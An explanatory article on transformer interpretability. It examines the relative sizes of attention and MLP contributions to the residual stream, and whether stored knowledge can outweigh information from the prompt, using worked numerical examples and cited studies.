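# Attention and MLP contributions to the transformer residual stream: their relative size, and whether stored knowledge can swamp context

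## How a transformer builds its representation by addition

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. For every position in a text, it produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. It keeps one list of numbers per position, and its layers change that list by adding to it. Attention layers add information from other positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, also called feed-forward networks) add what they compute from that position's own list.

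Since the result is a sum, researchers can measure the size of each term, and they have done so in many models. Facts in a user's prompt enter the prediction through attention, while much of what a model learned in training seems to be stored in its MLPs. This raises the concern that if the MLP terms are far larger than the attention terms, they might outweigh what the user wrote.

### Vectors and their sizes

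A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts four tokens in "Colosseum" for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model then turns each token into an initial vector, an ordered list of numbers called the token's embedding. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model analyzed in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers.

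As a two-dimensional example, suppose the vector at some position is h = (3, 4) and a layer adds v = (2, 0).

The norm of a vector is its length, so h = (3, 4) has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5 and v = (2, 0) has norm 2. The relative contribution of v is its norm divided by that of h, 2/5 = 0.4. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, 3×2 + 4×0 = 6. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms, 6/(5×2) = 0.6. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The new sum, h + v = (5, 4), has a norm of about 6.4, which is less than 5 + 2 = 7 because h and v point in different directions.

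Later parts of the model read the sum by taking its dot product with directions fixed in training, called readout directions. The reading along (1, 0) rises from 3 to 5, while the reading along (0, 1) stays at 4. The added vector is only 40% as long as the original, but it raises one reading by two thirds and doesn't change the other. An added vector's length therefore doesn't determine how much it changes a reading, and a changed reading may not change the model's answer.

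### The two additions in each layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the standard layer in four steps, given here with slightly simpler symbols:

a = Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(h′))

h_next = h′ + m

The vectors a and m are the contributions of the attention layer and the MLP, and Norm is a rescaling step. Each layer computes on a rescaled copy of h but adds its output to the unscaled original, an arrangement called pre-norm. The first transformers, in 2017, normalized after each addition instead. According to *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), pre-norm became the default in many modern models because it made training more stable. The Gemma 3 models also normalize the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it, so in those models the contribution is the normalized output.

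Substituting each layer's equations into the next one's unrolls the whole computation. With e for the embedding and L layers, the final vector at a position is

h_final = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L.

In Gemma-3-4B, the final representation is a sum of 69 terms. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

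Csordás and colleagues measure the relative size of contributions by dividing the norm of *a* by the norm of *h*, and the norm of *m* by the norm of *h′*. They also measure the cosine between each contribution and the stream it joins. They interpret a positive cosine as strengthening what is already there, a negative one as erasing it, and one near zero as writing something new. They add that the cosine would be harder to interpret if a layer did several of these at once.

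The unrolled sum is exact for any single run of the model, but it does not predict what would happen if one term were different. Every later layer takes the earlier terms as input and responds nonlinearly, so changing a₅ also changes m₅, a₆ and everything after. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a network without any residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, so the additive form alone guarantees little about how interventions behave. A component's own term in the sum can therefore differ a good deal from the total effect of removing that component.

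### How an attention head fetches information

The embedding depends only on the token itself and so carries no context, as *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) points out. Attention layers then add information from other tokens to the stream at each position. *Sightline* (2026) concludes that attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, because normalization and MLPs act on each position separately, except in hybrid models, where state-space layers also move it. If the word "Paris" early in a prompt affects the prediction at the last token of an ordinary transformer, some attention head must have carried the influence.

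An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each reading x, the normalized copy of the stream. To update position i, a head multiplies x at position i by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies x at each position j up to and including i by another matrix to get a key. The score of position j is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which yields positive attention weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

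The weights settle where the head looks. What it brings back depends on two more matrices, W_V and W_O. The first turns each x_j into a value vector, typically of only 64 or 128 numbers. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and W_O maps the average back to the full width of the stream. Because these steps are linear, one can move W_O inside the sum, a rearrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use throughout:

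head output at i = Σ_j A_ij · (W_O W_V x_j)

A_ij is the attention weight, and the bracketed term is the value output of token j before weighting. The attention layer's contribution a is the sum of its heads' outputs.

How much each token adds to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value output. Suppose one token has weight 0.88 and a value output of length 1, while another has weight 0.12 and a value output of length 20. The first adds a vector of length 0.88 and the second adds one of length 2.4. The viewer that Zahedi and colleagues built therefore ranks source tokens by attention weight times the length of the value vector, rather than by weight alone. Since the weights are positive and add up to 1, a head's output can never be longer than the longest value output, and it will be much shorter if the value outputs point in different directions and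 partly cancel.

### How an MLP adds stored values

An MLP has no access to other positions. In its classic form it multiplies x by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Taking the first matrix as a set of vectors k_u and the second as a set of vectors v_u gives

MLP(x) = Σ_u f(x · k_u) · v_u.

Each k_u works as a key. The better it matches the input, the larger its coefficient, and the more of the paired value v_u the MLP adds to the stream. These values are fixed weights, unrelated to the value vectors of attention. Many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen families, compute each coefficient by multiplying two match scores, but the MLP's output is still a weighted sum of stored vectors.

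Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the training text that best matched each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the matching texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

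The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the word that actually followed its key's best-matching text about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Although "memory" is a fair description of the form of the computation, an MLP usually combines hundreds of stored items rather than looking up a single one. Between 10% and 50% of the key-value pairs were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined output had a top-ranked word that differed from that of every individual value.

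Unlike attention weights, an MLP's coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so the limit on the size of a head's output doesn't apply to an MLP's.

### Normalization and the final prediction

The usual Norm in current models is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

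RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_n²)/n)

Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so the normalized output stays the same. A layer therefore receives the stream's direction but not its length, and the effect of a contribution depends on its size relative to the rest of the sum.

In the two-number example, with gains of 1, h = (3, 4) normalizes to (0.85, 1.13). Adding v gives (5, 4), which normalizes to (1.10, 0.88). The second entry of v is zero, but the second normalized value still falls by about a fifth because v makes the sum longer. A large contribution can therefore weaken a signal for later layers even when the two don't overlap.

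After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and takes the dot product of the result with each row of the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. These dot products are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. If we treat the RMS in the normalization as a fixed number, each logit is a sum of parts from the embedding, each head and each MLP. Ferrando and colleagues use this sum to calculate each component's direct contribution to a prediction.

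At this last step, the overall length of h_final does not affect which of two candidate answers the model prefers. If the answers are "Paris" and "Rome", let r be the "Paris" row minus the "Rome" row, with the gains folded in. The model prefers "Paris" whenever r · h_final is positive, and dividing by the RMS cannot change that sign. Adding a huge vector perpendicular to r makes the model less confident between the two answers but cannot reverse their order. This does not hold in the middle layers, because the rescaled readings there go into nonlinear functions.

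### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to the stream after a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, to show which words that vector already favors. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and warned that it reveals only some of what the vector holds. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible readings on the models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and attributes this partly to features changing form from layer to layer. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this by averaging, over many texts, how a small change at one layer shifts the final output.

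Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, then measures how the model's predictions change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They also warn of backup components that start working when the usual one fails. In one study, these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation can make an important component look minor.

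Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one the model computed on a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a component's output, inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Patching vectors from an altered prompt into a working run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching vectors from the working run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient.

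A model may not use a word that a lens can decode from one of its vectors when it produces an answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. A lens could decode the state at both the city's token and the answer position. Swapping in another state at the city's token redirected the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the state at the answer position.

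Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that if replacing one head shifts a logit difference by 0.5, the experiment doesn't show that the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. When they tested this on one well-studied pair of head types in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. They treat that result as exploratory, and it covers a single connection in a small, old model.

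### Can context be present and still lose?

The prompt "In this story the Colosseum stands in Paris. The Colosseum is in the city of" creates a knowledge conflict, because the model learned in training that the answer is Rome. Suppose a head at the last token gives "Paris" an attention weight of 0.9, and its output adds 2 along the direction r that separates the two answers, where positive values favor "Paris". If everything else in the sum adds −3 along r, the total is −1 and the model outputs "Rome", even though the head attended to the right word and added its information to the stream.

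In real models, can the contextual part of the sum be present and correctly attended to, yet too small to affect the answer? The −3 could come from contributions that systematically favor Rome (a competing signal) or from many unrelated vectors that happen to overlap with r (interference). The contextual signal could also be lost earlier, if it is too weak for some middle layer that would otherwise have acted on it.

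Small vectors can have large effects when they point in the right direction. On prompts asking for a country's capital, Zahedi and colleagues swapped one country for another at the country's own token, using the Jacobian lens to pick the directions. The edit moved the vector by only 1–5% of its length, but the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs. Random edits of the same size almost never worked. The same kind of edit failed nearly every time on antonyms and translations, apparently because the lens could not find the right direction for those words. However, the experimenters chose these directions for their effect, and the vector a head adds in ordinary use may not point in such an effective direction.

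Comparing the sizes of attention and MLP outputs doesn't show how much of the information is contextual (from the prompt) and how much is parametric (from the weights). The distinction between attention and MLPs does overlap with the one between contextual and parametric information, however. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) found that models without MLPs fall short mainly on tokens where the context offers little help, as one would expect if MLPs hold much of the stored knowledge.

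However, the split between MLPs and attention only partly matches the split between stored knowledge and context. MLPs also combine information that attention has brought in, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, so part of what an MLP adds is contextual. Attention carries a subject's attributes to the last token even when the prompt never stated them, and some heads retrieve stored facts themselves. An MLP output three times as long as the attention output in the same layer therefore does not show that memory outweighs context three to one. To isolate the contextual part, we have to change the context, for instance by replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in the story, and see which terms of the sum change.

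## When a small vector survives in a large sum

A small contextual vector can affect the answer only if a later component or the output layer reads it. Whether that happens depends on the vector's length and on the directions in which components read and write.

### How components share the stream

Every component reads the stream through one fixed matrix and writes to it through another. Without normalization, if an early head adds W_O z to the stream, where z is its averaged value vector, and a later layer multiplies the stream by W_I, that layer receives W_I W_O z from the head, plus a similar term from every other component. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O the virtual weights between the two, which work like a direct connection even when many layers lie in between.

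If a component reads only along directions perpendicular to those a head writes in, it receives nothing from that head, however long the added vector is. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a head builds its output from only 64 or 128 numbers. It can therefore write only to a subspace, the set of vectors formed by combining 64 or 128 fixed directions. Two heads could easily write to subspaces that share no directions and never interfere with each other.

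Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and they expect them to be in high demand. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons (the key-value pairs described earlier) as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and about as many have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by writing roughly the opposite of what they read.

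Models also seem to represent more properties of a text, such as whether it is in French or mentions a dog, than they have dimensions. Researchers call these properties features and the crowding superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features have to overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the strengths of all three features exactly. If all three features are equally strong, their vectors add up to zero, which is indistinguishable from a text that has none of them. Overlapping features can therefore coexist as long as few of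 them are active at once.

### Signal and noise along one direction

A linear reader takes the dot product of the sum with some direction r. Shi and colleagues split the result into the signal from the wanted feature, cross-talk from other features that overlap with r, and a remainder that belongs to no feature. If we count everything except the signal as noise, we get a signal-to-noise ratio. With s for the contribution of interest, n for everything else in the sum, and r scaled to length 1,

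SNR = |r · s| / (typical size of r · n),

where the typical size is the root mean square over many inputs. The ratio of norms, ‖s‖/‖n‖, leaves r out altogether.

The two ratios can be far apart because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, that is 1/64. An unrelated vector therefore adds only about 1/64 of its length to the reading along r, while a vector that points along r adds all of it. If everything else in the sum is unrelated to r, then

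SNR ≈ √d × |cos(s, r)| × ‖s‖/‖n‖.

In an invented example, a signal of norm 2 points exactly along r and is added to an unrelated vector of norm 20. The signal adds 2 to the reading, while the unrelated vector, though ten times as long, typically adds or subtracts 20/64, or about 0.31. The signal-to-noise ratio is 6.4, and the noise would reverse the sign of the reading in fewer than one in a billion cases.

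Now suppose there are 32 independent, unrelated vectors of norm 20, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their readings partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number, to about 0.31 × √32 ≈ 1.8. The signal is now less than 2% as long as the rest of the sum, but the signal-to-noise ratio along r falls only to 1.1, and noise would reverse the sign about 13% of the time.

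The right sign is enough to choose between two answers, but to beat every other token in a vocabulary of 128,000, the signal has to exceed the largest of about 128,000 noise readings. If those readings were independent, the largest would be four to five times the typical size, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.4 would usually be enough and a ratio of 1.1 would not.

All of this assumes that the signal points along r. If its cosine with r is 0.25, the two ratios fall to 1.6 and 0.3. If its direction is random relative to r, the signal-to-noise ratio is typically about as small as the ratio of norms. A head output that one reader detects easily can therefore be nearly undetectable to another.

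### Interference and competing signals

The unrelated vectors in this example are interference, whereas an MLP that has stored the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome would add a competing signal. Let r again be the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome", and suppose the MLP's output has norm 20 and a cosine of −0.15 with r. The output is nearly perpendicular to r, at about 99 degrees, but it still adds −3 to the reading. Combined with the +2 from the context, this gives the total of −1 in the earlier Colosseum example. A cosine of −0.1 would be enough to cancel the contextual signal.

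Competing signals also add up faster than unrelated vectors. Suppose the MLP output in each of 32 layers has norm 20 and a cosine of −0.01 with the direction being read. That cosine is smaller in magnitude than the 1/64 expected by chance, so no single output would stand out. Together they add 32 × 20 × (−0.01) = −6.4 to the reading, while 32 unrelated vectors would typically shift it by 1.8 either way. Many small biases toward "Rome" could therefore outweigh the context even if each one looked like noise.

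A wider stream reduces interference, since random overlaps shrink as d grows, but it doesn't weaken a competing signal whose cosine with r stays the same. Averaging over many differently worded prompts about the Colosseum can separate the two, because interference from the wording tends to average out while a stored preference for "Rome" remains. The MLP's output has a norm of 20 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by its norm.

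Accidental overlaps can also add up instead of canceling. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k. A width that grows with k, up to a logarithmic factor, can be enough for sparse-optimization methods, which search for the few features that best explain the vector. Part of the apparent limit on the stream is therefore a limit of linear readouts. Whether a transformer's later layers do anything like this search is a separate question.

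### What normalization does to a small signal

RMSNorm divides the whole sum by a single number. Signal, interference and competing signals all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The learned gains don't change this, because they are fixed and we can fold them into r.

Normalization does change the absolute size of the reading. The RMS of a vector is its norm divided by √d, which is also the typical reading of an unrelated vector of that norm. In both versions of the example, the unrelated vectors make up nearly the whole sum, so the noise in the reading is about 1 after normalization. The signal is 2 in both versions before normalization. Afterward, it is 6.4 with one unrelated vector and 1.1 with 32.

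The reading would fall to 1.1 even if all 32 vectors were exactly perpendicular to r and caused no interference. A later neuron that activates only when its reading exceeds 3 would then no longer respond to the context. But the information is still in the stream. Cirrincione (2026) proves in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that, under mild conditions, layer normalization (the older variant, which also subtracts the mean) preserves the number of independent directions among a set of token vectors. It can weaken a signal, but it doesn't generally erase the direction that carries it.

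Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the final normalization. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that have unusually large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. Their output makes the stream vector longer, so the final normalization scales down all the logits and the model becomes less confident.

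To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalization factor change and then holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had about the same effect. For the six neurons they had picked out, holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect, in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, and changing them had little effect on which token ranked first. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also supports this explanation, since it reports that such neurons have almost no effect on the logits in models without the normalization step.

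### How far trained models depart from random directions

Random directions are a convenient baseline, but training can arrange the real ones more or less favorably. For N features whose directions have equal length in d dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues give implies that the average squared cosine between two features is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). When there are many more features than dimensions, this is about 1/d, the same as for random directions, so training can't push the average overlap below the random level. It could still make features that often occur together overlap less, by making features that rarely occur together overlap more.

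Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured the alignment between components directly from the weights. For a component that writes through matrix W and a later one that reads through matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is simply the size of the cosine between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction. If the orientation is random, C² is 1/d on average, so the chance level for d = 4,096 is again about 1/64.

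Wang calculated C for seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Averaged over the three ways a head reads (for its queries, keys and values), 70–89% of head pairs in each model were more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialized models, only 2–3% of pairs were that far above chance, and as few were that far below. Some trained pairs were strongly coupled, while others were closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. For values, which determine what a head copies, weak coupling was more common. In GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs were well below chance and 25% were well above it. So when most heads copy information, they pick up unusually little of what most earlier heads have written. Wang leaves the reason open, but this should reduce interference.

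Most pairs of MLP neurons, by contrast, were at about the chance level. But of some 620 million pairs in GPT-2 small, 140,927 had a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, where chance predicts 14. The random-vector calculation looks about right for typical pairs of neurons and wrong for most pairs of heads. Wang's map shows which connections the weights allow, but not how much passes through them on a particular prompt.

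Heads also do not each have a separate part of the stream, even though there would be room for it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the heads within one layer and found that they tend to read from more distinct subspaces than chance would predict, while the subspaces they write to overlap at the random level or slightly above it. Both effects were weak. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a much stronger overlap between two GPT-2 heads that add information about a token's position in the text. They wrote this information into nearly the same two-dimensional subspace, with an average squared cosine of 0.61, compared with 0.004 for random subspaces of that size.

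### Narrow channels and crowding in GPT-2

A small vector can carry a signal that needs only one or two dimensions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found signals of this kind in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had identified "inhibition heads" that write a signal to the stream. It had also identified a "mover head" in a later layer that reads the signal, attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

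Merullo and colleagues first calculated the coupling between whole heads (the same coefficient that Wang later used), but it was too noisy to pick out these known connections. The connections became much clearer when they used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components that each write along a single line. In one inhibition head, a single component was coupled to the mover head five standard deviations more strongly than the average component. Removing the most strongly coupled component from one inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for "Mary" by 7–14%, although it had little effect for one of the four heads. The researchers could also make the mover head attend to either the first or the second name by setting an inhibition head's output to different points along the line.

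They then gave the model a harder task. Each prompt named a list of objects and repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. They could no longer direct the mover head to every object by moving along a single line, but they could by moving through a three-dimensional space spanned by components of the inhibition heads. Each list position had its own region of this space, and moving between regions switched the mover head from one position to another. The regions became smaller as the number of objects grew, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

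When Merullo and colleagues set the three components to a point in the right region, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Choosing the point required knowing the correct answer's position, so the intervention helps diagnose the failure but isn't a practical fix. It suggests that the model fails partly because it doesn't reliably select the right region of a small, crowded space. Here contextual signals interfere with each other even without a large vector of stored knowledge to swamp them.

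Wang's deletion experiments also suggest that a few dimensions can matter a lot, though the results need careful interpretation. Wang selected two directions using the weights, and in some models also the average stream at each position, then removed them from the stream at every layer. The experiments tested induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so the model could predict the second half only from context. In Pythia-6.9B, removing these 2 of 4,096 dimensions eliminated 89.5% of the benefit the model gets from seeing the sequence the first time, compared with 0.2% for two random dimensions.

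But the same deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,400 on (geometric) average. A model that damaged will stop copying too. The result for GPT-2 small is more informative, because the deletion removed 92.3% of the benefit and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, a factor of about 5, though that is still a lot of damage. The experiment shows that two dimensions can be vital to a model, and gives weaker evidence that they form a dedicated channel for context.

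### Whether attention and MLPs write to separate subspaces

If attention and the MLPs wrote to separate dimensions, MLP outputs of any size could interfere with attention's output only by shrinking it through normalization. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how many dimensions each kind of layer uses.

They used a measure called effective rank. One collects many output vectors in a matrix and calculates its singular values, which show how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p_k, and

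effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If three directions have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.9. Multiplying every output by ten leaves the effective rank unchanged, so it doesn't measure the vectors' length.

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors each from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the other two. The gap appeared across layers and datasets, and in models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

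They also tested how many dimensions of each component's output the model needs. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the output and then restored it one direction at a time, starting with the directions of greatest variation. For attention, restoring 39.1% of the dimensions recovered 99% of the lost performance. The MLP needed 95.3%, and the residual stream 96.9%. They attribute attention's low rank largely to the output matrix W_O, which further compresses the combined output of the heads, and they suggest that the subspaces of different heads overlap.

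Attention can write to fewer dimensions of the stream than the MLP and still share most of them with it. A component that writes only along one line in a plane has rank 1, a component that writes anywhere in the plane has rank 2, and the line lies inside the plane. In the measured layer, the attention subspace takes up 39.1% of the space and the MLP subspace takes up 95.3%, so they must share at least 39.1 + 95.3 − 100 = 34.4% of the space's dimensions. That is about 88% of the dimensions in the attention subspace, so by this measure, nearly everything attention writes in that layer goes to directions that the MLP also uses.

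At a single token, the attention and MLP outputs may still be nearly perpendicular, as two random vectors in the same high-dimensional space usually are. The shared subspace only means that no fixed division of the stream separates them for every input.

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (November 2026) found that attention raises effective rank and MLPs lower it. Effective rank here measures how varied the stream's vectors are across the token positions of one prompt, so the finding doesn't contradict the point above, though it may seem to. Eliasof recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three multiple-choice datasets. At the layer where this variety was lowest, attention increased it by about 5% on average, and the MLP reduced it by about 7%. The signs were the same in all six combinations of model and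 dataset, but the confidence intervals were wide (roughly 1% to 11% for attention and 2% to 13% for the MLP).

Both findings can be true. Attention outputs can occupy relatively few dimensions over a large body of text and still make the positions in one prompt differ more from each other, if they add to directions in which those positions had been similar. Within one prompt, an MLP can mostly strengthen a few already dominant directions, even if it uses nearly all dimensions over the larger body of text. We can't tell from either measurement whether an MLP output overlaps with the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome".

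### When patching a subspace misleads

To find out which subspace carries a signal, researchers often use a narrower form of activation patching, in which they replace only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model may not store the city along v, even if this patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

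In a toy example, an activation has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces B's component along v, −1/√2, with A's, 1/√2. This adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's activation, giving (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produced, and the answer changes even though the model does not normally use this activation to tell the prompts apart.

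Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. The diagonal correlates with the prompt because of the disconnected direction and affects the output because of the dormant one. They found such a case in the task with John and Mary. An optimization method picked out a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Such cases are especially likely in an MLP's hidden activations. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues argue that the problem is less likely in the residual stream, where they located a direction that does encode the position of the names.

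One way to check is to remove the disconnected part of v and patch along what remains. In the two-number example, that leaves (0, 1). Both prompts have the value 0 along this direction, so the patch no longer does anything. With a direction that the model really uses, the patch would still have an effect.

Merullo and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing their patches with a baseline reported by Makelov and colleagues. Patching the inhibition subspaces removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original name on average, compared with −8% for the baseline. It reversed the answer in 35% of cases, compared with none for the baseline. They had also found their directions in the weights, without optimizing for an effect on the output, which makes an illusion less likely. The same caution applies to proposals that divide the stream into one subspace for context and another for stored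 knowledge, because an edit that switches a model between the two could be activating a route that the model does not normally use.

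## How large the value outputs of attention are

In the Colosseum example, even with an attention weight of 0.9 on "Paris", the head would add almost nothing to the reading, instead of 2, if the value output of "Paris" were short. Researchers first measured the lengths of value outputs in BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Later studies examined decoder-only models such as Llama, which predict each token from the ones before it.

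### Three norms that are easy to confuse

Studies measure the size of attention's "values" at three points: the raw value vector W_V x_j, the value output W_O W_V x_j, and the head output, which is the attention-weighted sum of the value outputs.

A token can look important at one of these points and unimportant at another. Suppose two tokens have the raw value vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1), and W_O multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 2. The first token's raw vector is ten times as long as the second's, but its value output is only half as long, with length 1 compared with 2. Next, suppose two tokens have the value outputs (0, 2) and (0, −2), each with an attention weight of 0.5. Each weighted value output has length 1, but the head output is zero because they cancel. The attention layer then adds its heads' outputs, which can also cancel each other.

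*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) measures value vectors after multiplication by W_O, because the result is essentially what the head adds to the stream. Many other studies use the raw value vectors, which a model keeps in memory while it generates text.

### Weighting attention by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each token's contribution to a head as

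‖A_ij · W_O W_V x_j‖,

the norm of its value output after multiplication by the attention weight. They ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 excerpts from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the value outputs' lengths (before weighting) was 22% of their mean. Variation of that size rarely matters when one token has ten times the weight of another. In the most variable head, however, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

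The differences were also systematic. Every input to BERT begins with a special marker and has a separator after each paragraph. Heads gave these tokens, along with periods and commas, very large attention weights, but their weighted value outputs were generally small. Attention weight and value output length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so separators with more weight tended to have shorter value outputs.

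The short value outputs of separators explain why earlier research had found that changing the attention weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. Those researchers had suggested that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing to add, and the short value outputs support this. Common words also tended to have shorter value outputs than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency.

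To check the measure against human judgment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match English words with their German sources. For the English word the model had just read, the best layer's error rate was 29.8% when they picked the German word with the largest attention weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the longest weighted value output. For the English word the model was about to write, the layer with the longest contributions had an error rate of 83%. The longest vectors in this model carried information about the word just read and did poorly at identifying the next word's source.

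In more recent models the lengths vary more. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that value norms differ between tokens by a factor of up to about 100. Memory compression tests whether this matters, because a program that deletes stored tokens has to estimate which ones the model can do without. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, deleted half of the stored tokens, ranking them by attention weight multiplied by the size of the raw value vector (the sum of its absolute entries). Compared with two methods that use weights alone, this did better on 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks in two 7-billion-parameter models, although many of the differences were small. *KVCompose* tested a similar correction and still concluded that attention weights alone were reliable for its own method.

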